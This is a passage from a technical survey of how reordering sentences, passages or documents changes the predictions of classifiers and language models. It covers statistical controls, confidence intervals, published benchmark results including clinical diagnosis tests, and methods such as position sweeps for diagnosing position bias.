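Repeating the same prompt changed 16.8% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, and changing the order raised this by only about 4 points. Its flip rate of 34.2%, reported alone, would therefore overstate its sensitivity to order. The other two models showed no clear difference between reordering and repeating.

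Satla and Nagaraj found a larger excess in some models. They compared one reordering of the options with one exact repeat for 41 model versions, on up to 60 questions each. Reordering changed 8 more answers per 100 than repeating did in one group of versions and 17 more in another. In a third group, where they had not set a temperature, the excess was 0.6 per 100 and could have been zero. The groups contained different models, so these results don't show that temperature caused the difference between them.

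The excess is only a rough estimate of how many flips order causes. Both order and random variation can flip the same text, and the excess can even be negative by chance. The estimate can also be wrong if the control is run only on the original order. The job application scores 0.81 in its original order, so a little random variation would almost never lead to a rejection. In the order E D A B C it scores 0.55, and the same variation might. A tester who ran the control only on the original order would therefore attribute too many flips to order. Repeating every ordering several times avoids this problem but requires more runs.

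Score measures also need a control, because a range or an average absolute change can't be negative, so random variation can only push it above zero. Zhang and colleagues asked each unchanged question 20 times to estimate this effect. They drew random samples from those answers and treated some as if they came from the altered question. They then calculated how much change random variation alone produced and subtracted it from their results.

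For a single text, a tester can use a permutation test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a general version for any kind of output, but the test is simple for labels. Suppose a language model shortlists an applicant in 9 of 10 runs with the original order and in 3 of 10 with a new order (these figures are invented). The tester pools the 20 labels, splits them at random into two groups of 10, and repeats this many times. A gap of six or more between the groups occurs in only about 2% of splits, so the new order probably made a difference. However, a tester who did this for 1,000 applications would expect up to about 20 results this extreme even if order had no effect.

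### Counting documents, not predictions

Testing 200 texts in six orderings each produces 1,200 predictions, but they don't carry as much information as predictions for 1,200 different texts. If a classifier gets one ordering of a text right, it will probably get the others right too. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the loss. If each text has n predictions with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent predictions by a factor of

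1 + ρ(n − 1)

With six orderings and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 5, so the 1,200 predictions are equivalent to about 240 independent ones. If accuracy is 80%, the correct 95% interval is about ±5.1 points, but ignoring the correlation would give ±2.3.

Resampling by document, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The tester draws 200 texts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all six predictions for each text drawn. The tester then calculates the measure of interest on this new collection and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a formula, the clustered standard error, that makes a similar adjustment. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on such formulas are unreliable with fewer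 than a few hundred data points.

When texts come in groups, such as ten applications that use the same template, the tester should draw whole groups rather than individual texts. Satla and Nagaraj did this for questions that shared a premise.

Adding texts usually reduces uncertainty more than adding orderings of each text. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to one question from the noise due to having a limited set of questions. Extra orderings can average out variation within a text, but they don't reduce the noise from having few texts. If results for different orderings of the same text have a correlation of 0.8, going from one ordering per text to six narrows the interval for accuracy by about 9%, while testing six times as many texts narrows it by 59%.

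### Facet-Probe

The Facet-Probe audit by Paruchuri and colleagues applies many of these measures. In May 2026, the researchers ran 18 models, 6 commercial and 12 open, on questions from 12 datasets, for more than 400,000 trials in total. The audit tests question answering, not text classification, and much of it involves images. In different parts of the audit, the researchers reordered answer options, text passages, retrieved documents, images, or mixtures of text and images.

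The passages and documents are the closest to sentences. In the passage test, each question came with three to six short passages from datasets such as HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage. In the document test, each question came with two to six whole documents, listed as a search engine might rank them. The table gives any-flip rates over six orderings. (A trial with three orderings had found most of the flips that six found, at half the cost.)

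| Model | Passages reordered | Documents reordered | Mean of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 41% | 28% | 36% |
| MedGemma 27B | 46% | 25% | 37% |
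| InternVL3.5 14B | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 42% | 37% | 39% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 46% | 28% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46% | 19% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 47% | 23% | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 50% | 28% | 42% |
| MedGemma 4B | 58% | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 57% | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 72% | 41% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 41% | 26% | 35% |

Every model was affected. More capable models flipped their answers much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between ability and flip rate. Some of this correlation is expected, because the researchers estimated ability from the same answers, and a model that is usually right has less room to flip. Models flipped their answers more often than their stated confidence implied, and changes to the prompt did not reliably help.

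These rates are probably higher than a classifier's would be under similar conditions. The answers to the passage and document questions were short free text, so a change of wording could count as a flip unless the clean-up removed it. The researchers also kept questions whose answer might not be in the passages, and a model is less likely to answer consistently when it has to guess.

The rates in the table also include random variation. The paper reports a full same-input control for only eight combinations of model and dataset, all with the two Gemini models at temperature 0. On medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped 20% of the time when the passages were reordered and 11% when the order stayed the same. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%. Reordering therefore added 9 and 6 points, and more than half of the flips might have happened anyway. In a broader set of runs at temperature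 0, reordering added an average of about 5 points for passages and 2 for documents. At higher temperatures, it added about 1 point for each.

The Claude and ChatGPT figures are harder to interpret because those models' interfaces did not accept a temperature of 0. In a separate check, three identical calls disagreed 28.7% of the time for ChatGPT 5.5 and 6.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Paruchuri and colleagues report that taking the majority answer of three calls for each ordering changed the commercial models' flip rates by no more than 4 points. This is some evidence that noise isn't the main cause of the flips, but a majority of three removes little noise when a model is almost evenly split between two answers. The differences between companies in the table may partly reflect how random each model's answers were.

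The researchers also fitted an item-response model, a type of statistical model that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. The probability that model m gives its own most common answer to question i under ordering o is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where

z = α_i (θ_m − β_i − δ_o − γ_{i,o})

Here θ_m is the model's ability, β_i is the question's difficulty, and α_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each question has six orderings, numbered 1 to 6. The term δ_o is a shift that all questions in a dataset share under ordering o, which the paper calls "systematic bias". The term γ_{i,o} is an extra shift for question i under ordering o, and the paper calls the typical size of these extra shifts "ordering noise".

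The typical size of γ was 0.105 for passages and 0.097 for documents, with heavily overlapping uncertainty intervals. On a question with α = 1, a shift of 0.1 would move a probability of 50% to only about 52.5%, which seems hard to reconcile with a flip rate of 41%. This is probably because γ has no subscript for the model, so it can only capture orderings that make a question harder or easier for all 18 models at once. If different orderings cause errors in different models, the formula counts the result as chance. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their meaningless text, where the questions whose results changed for one model were almost unrelated to those that changed for another.

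The average size of δ was even smaller, 0.012 for passages and 0.010 for documents, but this is not evidence that the models treated every position alike. Each question had its own random orderings, so ordering 3 might put the crucial passage first in one question and last in the next. A model that always relied on the opening passage could therefore change its answers constantly and still have a δ of about zero. Testers can detect such a preference only by recording where each passage stood and comparing the answers by position.

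## How much reordering changes predictions in published tests

In published tests that reorder the parts of a single text, the change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 9. When researchers rearrange a large collection of texts, the gap between the best and worst orders can reach 91 points. Most of these tests report accuracy rather than the share of predictions that changed, which may be larger than the change in accuracy.

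### Classifiers trained for a single task

In *A Systematic Comparison of Architectures for Document-Level Sentiment Classification*, Barnes, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested six types of neural network that predict the rating a reviewer gave. They used 50,000 Amazon reviews in each of English, French, German and Japanese, and 43,000 Norwegian reviews from another source. They trained each network on ordinary reviews, then compared its accuracy on reviews in their original order and on the same reviews with the sentences shuffled. Shuffling lowered accuracy in 22 of the 30 combinations of network and language.

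| Network | Average change in accuracy (points) | Change in Norwegian (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| ULMFiT, a pretrained recurrent network | 3.3 | 15.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Hierarchical attention network | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Attention network | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Hierarchical convolutional network | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The changes in the first three rows are drops from an average accuracy of about 64% before shuffling. The two hierarchical networks, which build a vector for each sentence and then combine the vectors, barely changed. But the plain attention network, which doesn't work sentence by sentence, was about as stable, so the hierarchy can't be the only reason for the stability.

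Document length explains some of the differences. Norwegian reviews averaged 27.8 sentences, against 3.9 to 13.2 in the other languages, and nearly all the accuracy that ULMFiT and multilingual BERT lost was on Norwegian. In the other four languages, ULMFiT's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points and BERT's by at most 0.8. Barnes and colleagues report an average drop of 5.6 points for Norwegian and Japanese together, the two languages with the longest reviews. However, their results by language show that drop for Norwegian alone and at most 1.7 points for Japanese, which is no worse than German or French. Something besides length may therefore set the Norwegian reviews apart.

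The convolutional network's result is odd. This type of network detects patterns in short windows of text, here two to five words long, and keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurs. Moving whole sentences should therefore change only the windows that span two sentences. Yet the network lost most in German (11.8 points), where the reviews had the fewest sentences and so the fewest boundaries between them. The paper doesn't explain why, and the 8.3-point average is probably a poor guide to convolutional networks in general.

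Length also matters because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The Norwegian reviews averaged 463 words, and many words are split into several tokens, so shuffling probably changed which sentences reached the model as well as their order.

The same limit complicates a test by Jha, Samavedhi and colleagues (2023) in *Transformer-based Models for Long-Form Document Matching*. Their classifiers predict whether two long documents are related, for example whether one research paper cites the other. The researchers used 15,000 pairs each of research papers, Wikipedia articles and patents. They cut the documents into 512-token blocks, shuffled the blocks before training, and then tested the classifiers on documents in their original order. This shows whether a model benefits from learning where information usually appears, rather than how well it performs on an unfamiliar order.

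On the research papers, accuracy fell significantly for three transformers (BERT, Longformer and SMITH) but not for three simpler networks. The study shows these results only as charts, without exact figures. BERT's drop is hard to interpret because it processed only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it trained on a random block of each paper and then classified papers by their openings. Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average research paper's 5,381. SMITH can process more than 8,000, so its drop is better evidence that order itself mattered.

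The training data can also determine whether order makes a difference. The mental-health classifiers in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* learned to distinguish posts in a Reddit forum on anxiety and depression from other posts. For some classifiers, the other posts were mostly about cooking and healthy food, and for others they were personal stories, such as accounts of relationship problems. The table shows how shuffling changed accuracy across four test sets covering depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicide. MentalBERT is a version of BERT adapted to text about mental health.

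| Classifier | Other posts | Sentences shuffled within each post | Sentences mixed between posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General, such as cooking | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +0.5 to +0.7 |
| BERT | Personal stories | −1.9 to −1.1 | −1.4 to −0.5 |
| MentalBERT | Personal stories | −1.4 to −0.5 | +0.5 to +1.3 |

Only the shuffling within posts is sentence reordering. The other test mixed sentences from different posts with the same label, which changes what each post says. Mixing can make classification easier, because a mixed post draws on several people's writing and is more likely to contain some sign of its label. BERT reached 100% accuracy on three of the four test sets that had general posts for comparison.

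Shuffling within posts may have had little effect on BERT when the other posts were about cooking because topic alone was enough to tell them apart, and shuffling doesn't change the topic. Distinguishing two kinds of personal story is harder and may depend partly on how the story unfolds. Truncation could also explain the difference. The classifiers processed only 128 tokens of each post, and the training posts averaged 145 words in the dataset with personal stories and 99 in the one with general posts. Shuffling would therefore have more often changed which sentences the model received in the dataset with personal stories.

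The dissertation describes the drops on personal stories as statistically significant, but some of its p-values don't match the test statistics beside them. For example, it pairs a t-score of −1.79 with a p-value below 0.01, and a t-score of −3.00 with a p-value of 0.05. It is safer to rely on the sizes of the changes, none of which exceeds 1.9 points.

Together with BERT's results on the shorter Amazon reviews, this suggests that a fine-tuned encoder would rarely lose more than about two points on short texts. A tester who finds a larger loss should first check whether reordering changed which text the software truncated.

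### Language models and clinical notes

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, report much larger changes. They compared two ways of predicting whether a child with abdominal pain has appendicitis. In one, a language model receives a note about the patient and returns a diagnosis. In the other, a hybrid system called ClaMPAPP uses a language model only to extract facts from the note and a separate program to make the prediction.

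The researchers created synthetic notes from tables of real patients' hospital data by inserting each patient's values into a fixed template written in the first person. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, then rewrote the result to sound more natural. For the reordered version, the researchers swapped the two halves of the filled-in template and had the model rewrite that too. The two versions of a note therefore differ in wording as well as order.

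They can also differ in content. The researchers checked 31 notes from one hospital against the original tables and found at least one error in 17 of them. About 3.4% of the facts they checked were missing, contradictory or otherwise wrong.

ClaMPAPP works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B extracts up to 36 variables from the note, such as temperature, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound.
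2. A set of fixed rules checks whether the values are plausible. For example, a temperature outside 35–42°C becomes a missing value.
3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, calculates the probability of appendicitis from the variables.

XGBoost always receives the variables in the same order, so reordering the note can change the prediction only by changing the extracted facts. The same model wrote the notes and extracted the facts, which may have made extraction easier than it would be with doctors' notes. The variables also include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at the time of diagnosis.

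The researchers trained XGBoost on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested every system on another 202 patients from that hospital and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. In the tables below, sensitivity is the percentage of appendicitis cases that the system detected, and specificity is the percentage of other patients it correctly cleared. Each cell gives the result for the original notes, then for the reordered ones.

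**Regensburg (86 of 202 patients had appendicitis)**

| System | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 85.1 → 80.7 | 97.7 → 100 | 75.9 → 66.4 | 6% |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 75.2 → 51.5 | 91.9 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 31.9 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 → 62.4 | 80.2 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 50.9 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 → 58.4 | 58.1 → 64.0 | 77.6 → 54.3 | 16% |
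| MedGemma 4B | 73.8 → 51.5 | 53.5 → 12.8 | 88.8 → 80.2 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 → 47.5 | 75.6 → 52.3 | 59.5 → 44.0 | 19% |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 43.6 → 44.6 | 98.8 → 95.3 | 2.6 → 6.9 | 4% |

**Düsseldorf (230 of 301 patients had appendicitis)**

| System | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 80.7 → 76.4 | 93.5 → 92.6 | 39.4 → 23.9 | 4% |
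| OpenAI o3-pro | 72.4 → 79.4 | 70.9 → 84.3 | 77.5 → 63.4 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 → 79.7 | 66.1 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 71.8 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4 → 76.1 | 67.0 → 80.9 | 81.7 → 60.6 | 16% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.8 → 70.1 | 61.3 → 70.9 | 76.1 → 67.6 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 → 72.1 | 75.2 → 80.9 | 56.3 → 43.7 | 7% |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 73.1 → 74.1 | 92.2 → 87.8 | 11.3 → 29.6 | 8% |

The paper doesn't report how many predictions changed, so the last column gives the minimum implied by its counts of correct predictions. At Regensburg, for example, o3-pro detected 79 appendicitis cases in the original notes and 67 in the reordered ones, and the number of patients it correctly cleared fell from 73 to 37. At least 12 + 36 = 48 of its 202 predictions therefore changed, or 24%.

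At Regensburg, reordering lowered the accuracy of five of the six language models by 11 to 24 points. The exception, OASST-Pythia, diagnosed almost everyone with appendicitis whether or not the notes were reordered. At Düsseldorf, all six models became more accurate, and GPT-5.5 and o3-pro did better than ClaMPAPP on the reordered notes. The abstract's claim of "marked degradation" in the language models under reordering is therefore true of only one hospital.

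Part of the explanation is that appendicitis was much more common among the Düsseldorf patients (76%, against 43% at Regensburg). GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all diagnosed it more often after the reordering at both hospitals. Diagnosing it more often tends to raise accuracy where most patients have the disease and lower it where most do not. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 9 points at Düsseldorf, but at least 16% of its labels changed, so the gain is not a sign of robustness. A program that diagnosed every Düsseldorf patient with appendicitis would have been right 76.4% of the time, the same accuracy as ClaMPAPP on the reordered notes.

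More frequent diagnosis doesn't fully explain the changes, however. At Regensburg, o3-pro originally diagnosed appendicitis in 92% of the children who had it and 37% of those who didn't. After the reordering, the figures were 78% and 68%, so the model barely separated the two groups. At Düsseldorf, it separated them about as well as before. Order alone doesn't readily explain why the same swap affected the two hospitals' results so differently.

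The rewriting could have contributed to the changes in predictions, but the reordered Regensburg notes must have kept some useful information, since ClaMPAPP detected every case of appendicitis from them. The researchers didn't run the same notes repeatedly, so some of the changes may be random variation. The results are best treated as the combined effect of reordering and rewriting.

ClaMPAPP was more stable than most of the models, and its labels had the smallest minimum change at Düsseldorf. But the paper reports identical results, including every count, for ClaMPAPP on the original Düsseldorf notes and for LightGBM, a different program that works directly from the hospital tables. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, ClaMPAPP's true change at Düsseldorf is unknown.

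Other clinical tests also find substantial effects. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which the order of clinical information changed language models' performance by 5% to 18%. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a test in which models received evidence about a patient step by step and could submit a diagnosis before seeing all of it. Reordering the evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final diagnoses, depending on the model. But a model that stops early may have seen different facts under different orders. When the researchers compared only cases in which the model had received the same set of evidence in both orders, 6.2% to 20.6% of the final diagnoses differed. (This leaves out one model that had only seven such cases.)

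### Pairs, passages and collections

Many tests of language models move units larger than a sentence. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three tasks that are effectively classification, one of which involves moving sentences. In that task, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, so swapping them should never change the label. The table gives F1 before and after the change of order. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

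| Task | Unit moved | Inputs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | sentences | 1,725 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Which answer would a person prefer? | answers | 1,958 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Which passage best addresses a query? | passages | 19,690 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. The largest drop, from 0.55 to 0.48, occurred when GPT-4o mini was given examples and had to choose between answers. The paper reports this as a 14.58% drop because it divides by the score after shuffling. Dividing by the original score, which is more usual, gives 12.7%.

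Guan and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make models more sensitive to order. The effect grew with length across these tasks, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of options. Shuffling nearly always lowered performance, whereas if the original order were arbitrary, a new one should help about as often as it hurts. The researchers suggest that the training data may have included some of the test data in its original order. The correct option may also have appeared more often in a position that the model tends to choose.

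The biggest effects come from large collections of separate texts. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen language models up to 2,000 short items at a time and asked which of two labels, such as positive and negative, was more common. In the main test, 1,100 items had one label and 900 the other. The researchers arranged each collection in seven patterns, most of which grouped items with the same label.

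Two of the models rarely gave a valid answer. For the other thirteen, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst patterns ranged from 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91 for Gemma 4 26B. These gaps overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the patterns were designed to put the majority label in particular places. Most of the accuracies also come from only 30 runs each, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of seven patterns. Even the smallest gap is well above that, though, and order effects were still visible with only 100 items.

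Many of the models may not have used every item. Chen and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models on the 2,000-item task, and in about four out of five runs it cited fewer than a quarter of the item numbers. Written reasoning can be an incomplete record of what a model does, but if the models did skip items, the order would determine which evidence affected the prediction, much as it does when a long document is cut off.

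### Sentence-level tests of recent models

Very few published tests have a current language model classify a text after changing only the order of its sentences. Bateni and Abdolali used fairly recent models, but they also changed the wording of their notes. Paruchuri and colleagues reordered whole passages and had models answer questions instead of assigning labels. Neither study shows how often a current model would change its label for an ordinary review or job application if the sentences were suitably reordered.

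*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner test of 2024 models, using yes-or-no puzzles in which several people make statements about one another's claims. The researchers shuffled the statements and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o gained 8.14 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.48, which left them almost level, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro barely changed.

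Software testers have long recognised sentence shuffling as a useful check, but they rarely report its effect separately. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules about how a program's output should respond to an edit, including the rule that shuffling sentences should leave it unchanged. They tested 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the models broke them 18% of the time on average. That average covers many kinds of edit, so it can't show how often shuffling alone changes the output. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. A reordering test that doesn't screen for suitable orderings could also count violations that aren't real faults.

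Shuffling has little effect on some tasks, even with capable models. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a mathematics problem from written reasoning. OLMo-3.1-32B still reached 78% accuracy with the lines of the reasoning shuffled, but only 1.33% with individual tokens shuffled, which breaks up words. Shuffled lines still contain the intermediate results and often the answer itself, so a model may not need to follow the argument. Similarly, a classifier can often recognise a complaint from a single sentence, wherever it appears.

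When the evidence is mixed, the prediction may depend on which part comes first or last. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that models generally detected harmful sentences best at the beginning of a long input. In *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), however, predicted court judgments favoured the party whose evidence came last.

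## Finding which positions carry weight and why

A position sweep, which moves one sentence through every position, can show which positions matter. A flip rate can't, because a classifier that favours the opening can have the same flip rate as one that responds to order haphazardly.

### Running and reading a position sweep

The classifier rejected the invented job application in the order D E C B A, which put the spell out of work (D) first and the hospital experience (A) last. To find out which of these placements mattered, the employer sweeps both sentences, along with the sentence about languages (E), which should have little effect. These scores are also invented.

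| Sentence moved | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hospital experience) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D (out of work) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| E (languages) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The score falls as A moves back and rises as D moves back, as it would if the classifier gave more weight to the first positions. Neither putting D first nor putting A last takes the score below the threshold of 0.50 on its own. Adding the two effects as logits gives an estimate of what they do together. Putting D first lowers the logit by 1.17, and putting A last lowers it by 0.60. Subtracting both from the original 1.45 gives −0.32, or a score of 0.42, which is close to the rejected version's 0.44. The rejection therefore probably needed both changes.

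A single sweep can mislead, as the sweep of E shows. Moving the languages sentence to the front lowers the score by 0.11, although speaking Portuguese should hardly count against the applicant. The score probably falls because the move pushes stronger sentences back. Some of D's apparent effect must come from the same shift. A fairer comparison is between D A B C E (0.57) and E A B C D (0.70), which keep A, B and C in the same places.

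To sweep a whole collection, a tester needs to choose a decisive sentence in each text. One way is to delete each sentence in turn and see which deletion changes the score most. Because texts differ in length, it makes sense to average the results by thirds or fifths of the text. The Position Sensitivity Index then reduces the averages to one number:

PSI = 1 − (lowest average ÷ highest average)

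A PSI of 0 means the averages are the same at every position, though they could all be poor. Like the score range, the index needs a same-input control.

### Harmful sentences in long prompts

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* describes a coarser version of a sweep. The researchers built prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from numbered sentences and asked three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to identify, by number, the sentences that were hateful, offensive or toxic. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences. To test position, they put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the prompt.

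The models generally detected harmful sentences best in the first third and worst in the last. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets. The researchers suggest that Mistral's attention mechanism gives middle tokens more coverage, but they didn't test this.

The position test was much narrower than the rest of the study. It used only 1,500-token prompts in which a quarter of the text was harmful, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds at 6,000 tokens or for a single harmful sentence. The models also labelled each sentence separately, whereas a model that labels a whole thread could miss several harmful sentences and still give the right answer.

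The texts were random collections of sentences, mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments, which makes the cause easier to narrow down. Neighbouring sentences were unconnected, so moving one couldn't break its context, and 1,500 tokens is well within what these models accept. The pattern might be different in a real discussion, where later comments depend on earlier ones for their meaning.

### Telling the causes apart

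At least four causes can produce a position effect, and more than one can be at work in the same classifier.

| Cause | What a sweep may show | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | a sudden change at a fixed token count | count tokens, then edit the text beyond the limit |
| Training data | the strongest position is where decisive evidence usually stood in training | retrain with the evidence moved |
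| Architecture | an effect that remains after training on evenly spread evidence | compare architectures trained on the same data |
| Neighbouring sentences | different effects depending on what stands next to the sentence | change the neighbours without moving the sentence |

A preliminary test is to add neutral text before the input, such as a paragraph about how the employer received the application. This moves all the sentences further from the start without changing their order or most of their neighbours. If the score changes, distance from the start may matter.

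However, the added text also makes the input longer. In the harmful-sentence study, adding harmless sentences made the harmful ones harder to detect, even when the number of harmful sentences stayed the same. The tester should therefore also try the same neutral text after the input, which adds the same length without moving anything. The difference between the two results is a better estimate of the effect of position. Several neutral texts are worth trying, since Zhang and colleagues found that even meaningless words can change a model's answers.

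### Truncation

Truncation is the easiest cause to check. The tester uses the classifier's tokenizer to count the tokens in each ordering, including any instructions, and compares the total with the software's limit, which may be lower than the model's. If every ordering fits, truncation isn't the cause.

If some orderings exceed the model's input limit, the model may have received different sentences under different orders. The tester can confirm the limit by replacing everything beyond it with nonsense. If the software cuts the text there, a classifier with no random variation will return exactly the same score.

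A model can also receive the whole text and make little use of the later part. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 transformer models that rank long documents by how well they match a query. On three standard benchmarks, no long-document model beat a version that received only the first 512 tokens by more than 5% on average. The relevant passages in such benchmarks tend to come early. On a test set built for the study, where the relevant passage always came after the first 512 tokens, many of the long-document models did no better than chance. Counting tokens would not have revealed this problem, because the models did receive the text.

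### Evidence from search

Much of the research on position effects concerns search systems rather than classifiers. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, tested whether such systems find a passage less reliably when the answer to the query comes late in it. Two types of model that turn passages into vectors without access to the query performed an average of 15.6% worse. Rerankers, which process the query and the passage together, were more robust, as was BM25, a keyword method that ignores word positions.

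An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), gives scores out of 100 for individual models. The table shows some of these scores for passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

| Model | Type | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | one vector per passage | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| voyage-3-large | one vector per passage | 89.9 | 86.7 |
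| NV-embed-v2 | one vector per passage | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | reranker | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| BM25 | keywords | 76.6 | 79.5 |

Only passages longer than 500 characters can have an answer that starts after that point, so some of the drop may be due to passage length. On longer passages, which the researchers divided into thirds, text-embedding-3-large fell from 86.1 for answers in the first third to 82.1 for answers in the last, while NV-embed-v2 rose slightly. Position effects are therefore common in this type of model but not inevitable.

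The 15.6% figure comes from retrieval and is not an estimate for classifiers. A search vector has to work for any question someone might ask, whereas a fine-tuned classifier is always used for the same question and can learn to keep the information relevant to it. A language model that receives instructions and a text together may behave more like a reranker.

### Where the evidence stood in training

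If the decisive sentence usually comes first in the training texts, a model can learn to rely on the opening. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) summarises earlier work that attributes early-position bias partly to people putting their main points first when they write. *PosIR* (2026) notes that the relevant passages in MS MARCO, a dataset that many search models train on, are heavily concentrated near the beginning of documents, and that models fine-tuned on it inherit and amplify this bias.

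The opening of a text may also differ from the rest in content. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) examines models that match images to captions. The long captions in their training data typically begin with a summary, and the models favour both early tokens and summary sentences. A tester who always moves the summary can't tell these two preferences apart.

Showing that the training data causes the effect requires changing the data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this with eight pretrained models, including BERT and small language models. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and used GPT-4o mini to write questions that could be answered from only one third. They kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended third clearly above the other two.

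They then fine-tuned each model four times, on about 41,000 examples each time. The answers were all in the first third of the document in one run, all in the middle third in another, all in the last third in another, and evenly spread in the fourth. Document lengths and training settings were the same in every run. All eight models came to favour the position they had trained on.

The preference also carried over to Korean. The table shows how Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned only on English, scored on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how high the right passage ranked among the top ten results.

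| Answers in training | 0–100 characters | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | Over 500 | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.639 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.337 | 0.300 | 0.530 |
| Middle third | 0.420 | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.434 | 0.390 | 0.341 | 0.438 |
| Last third | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.589 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.604 | 0.474 |
| Evenly spread | 0.621 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.528 | 0.167 |

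This makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned something about how GPT-4o mini phrases its questions. But early and late parts of an article also differ in what they cover, so the researchers moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document. Position shifted the average score by as much as 37.7 points out of 100 for the ModernBERT model trained on early answers, compared with 0.7 points for the version trained on evenly spread answers.

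Another of their tests comes closer to sentence reordering. They cut documents into five segments and reversed their order. On questions whose answers had been near the front, the early-trained ModernBERT model's score fell from 0.435 to 0.187, while the late-trained version's rose from 0.238 to 0.458.

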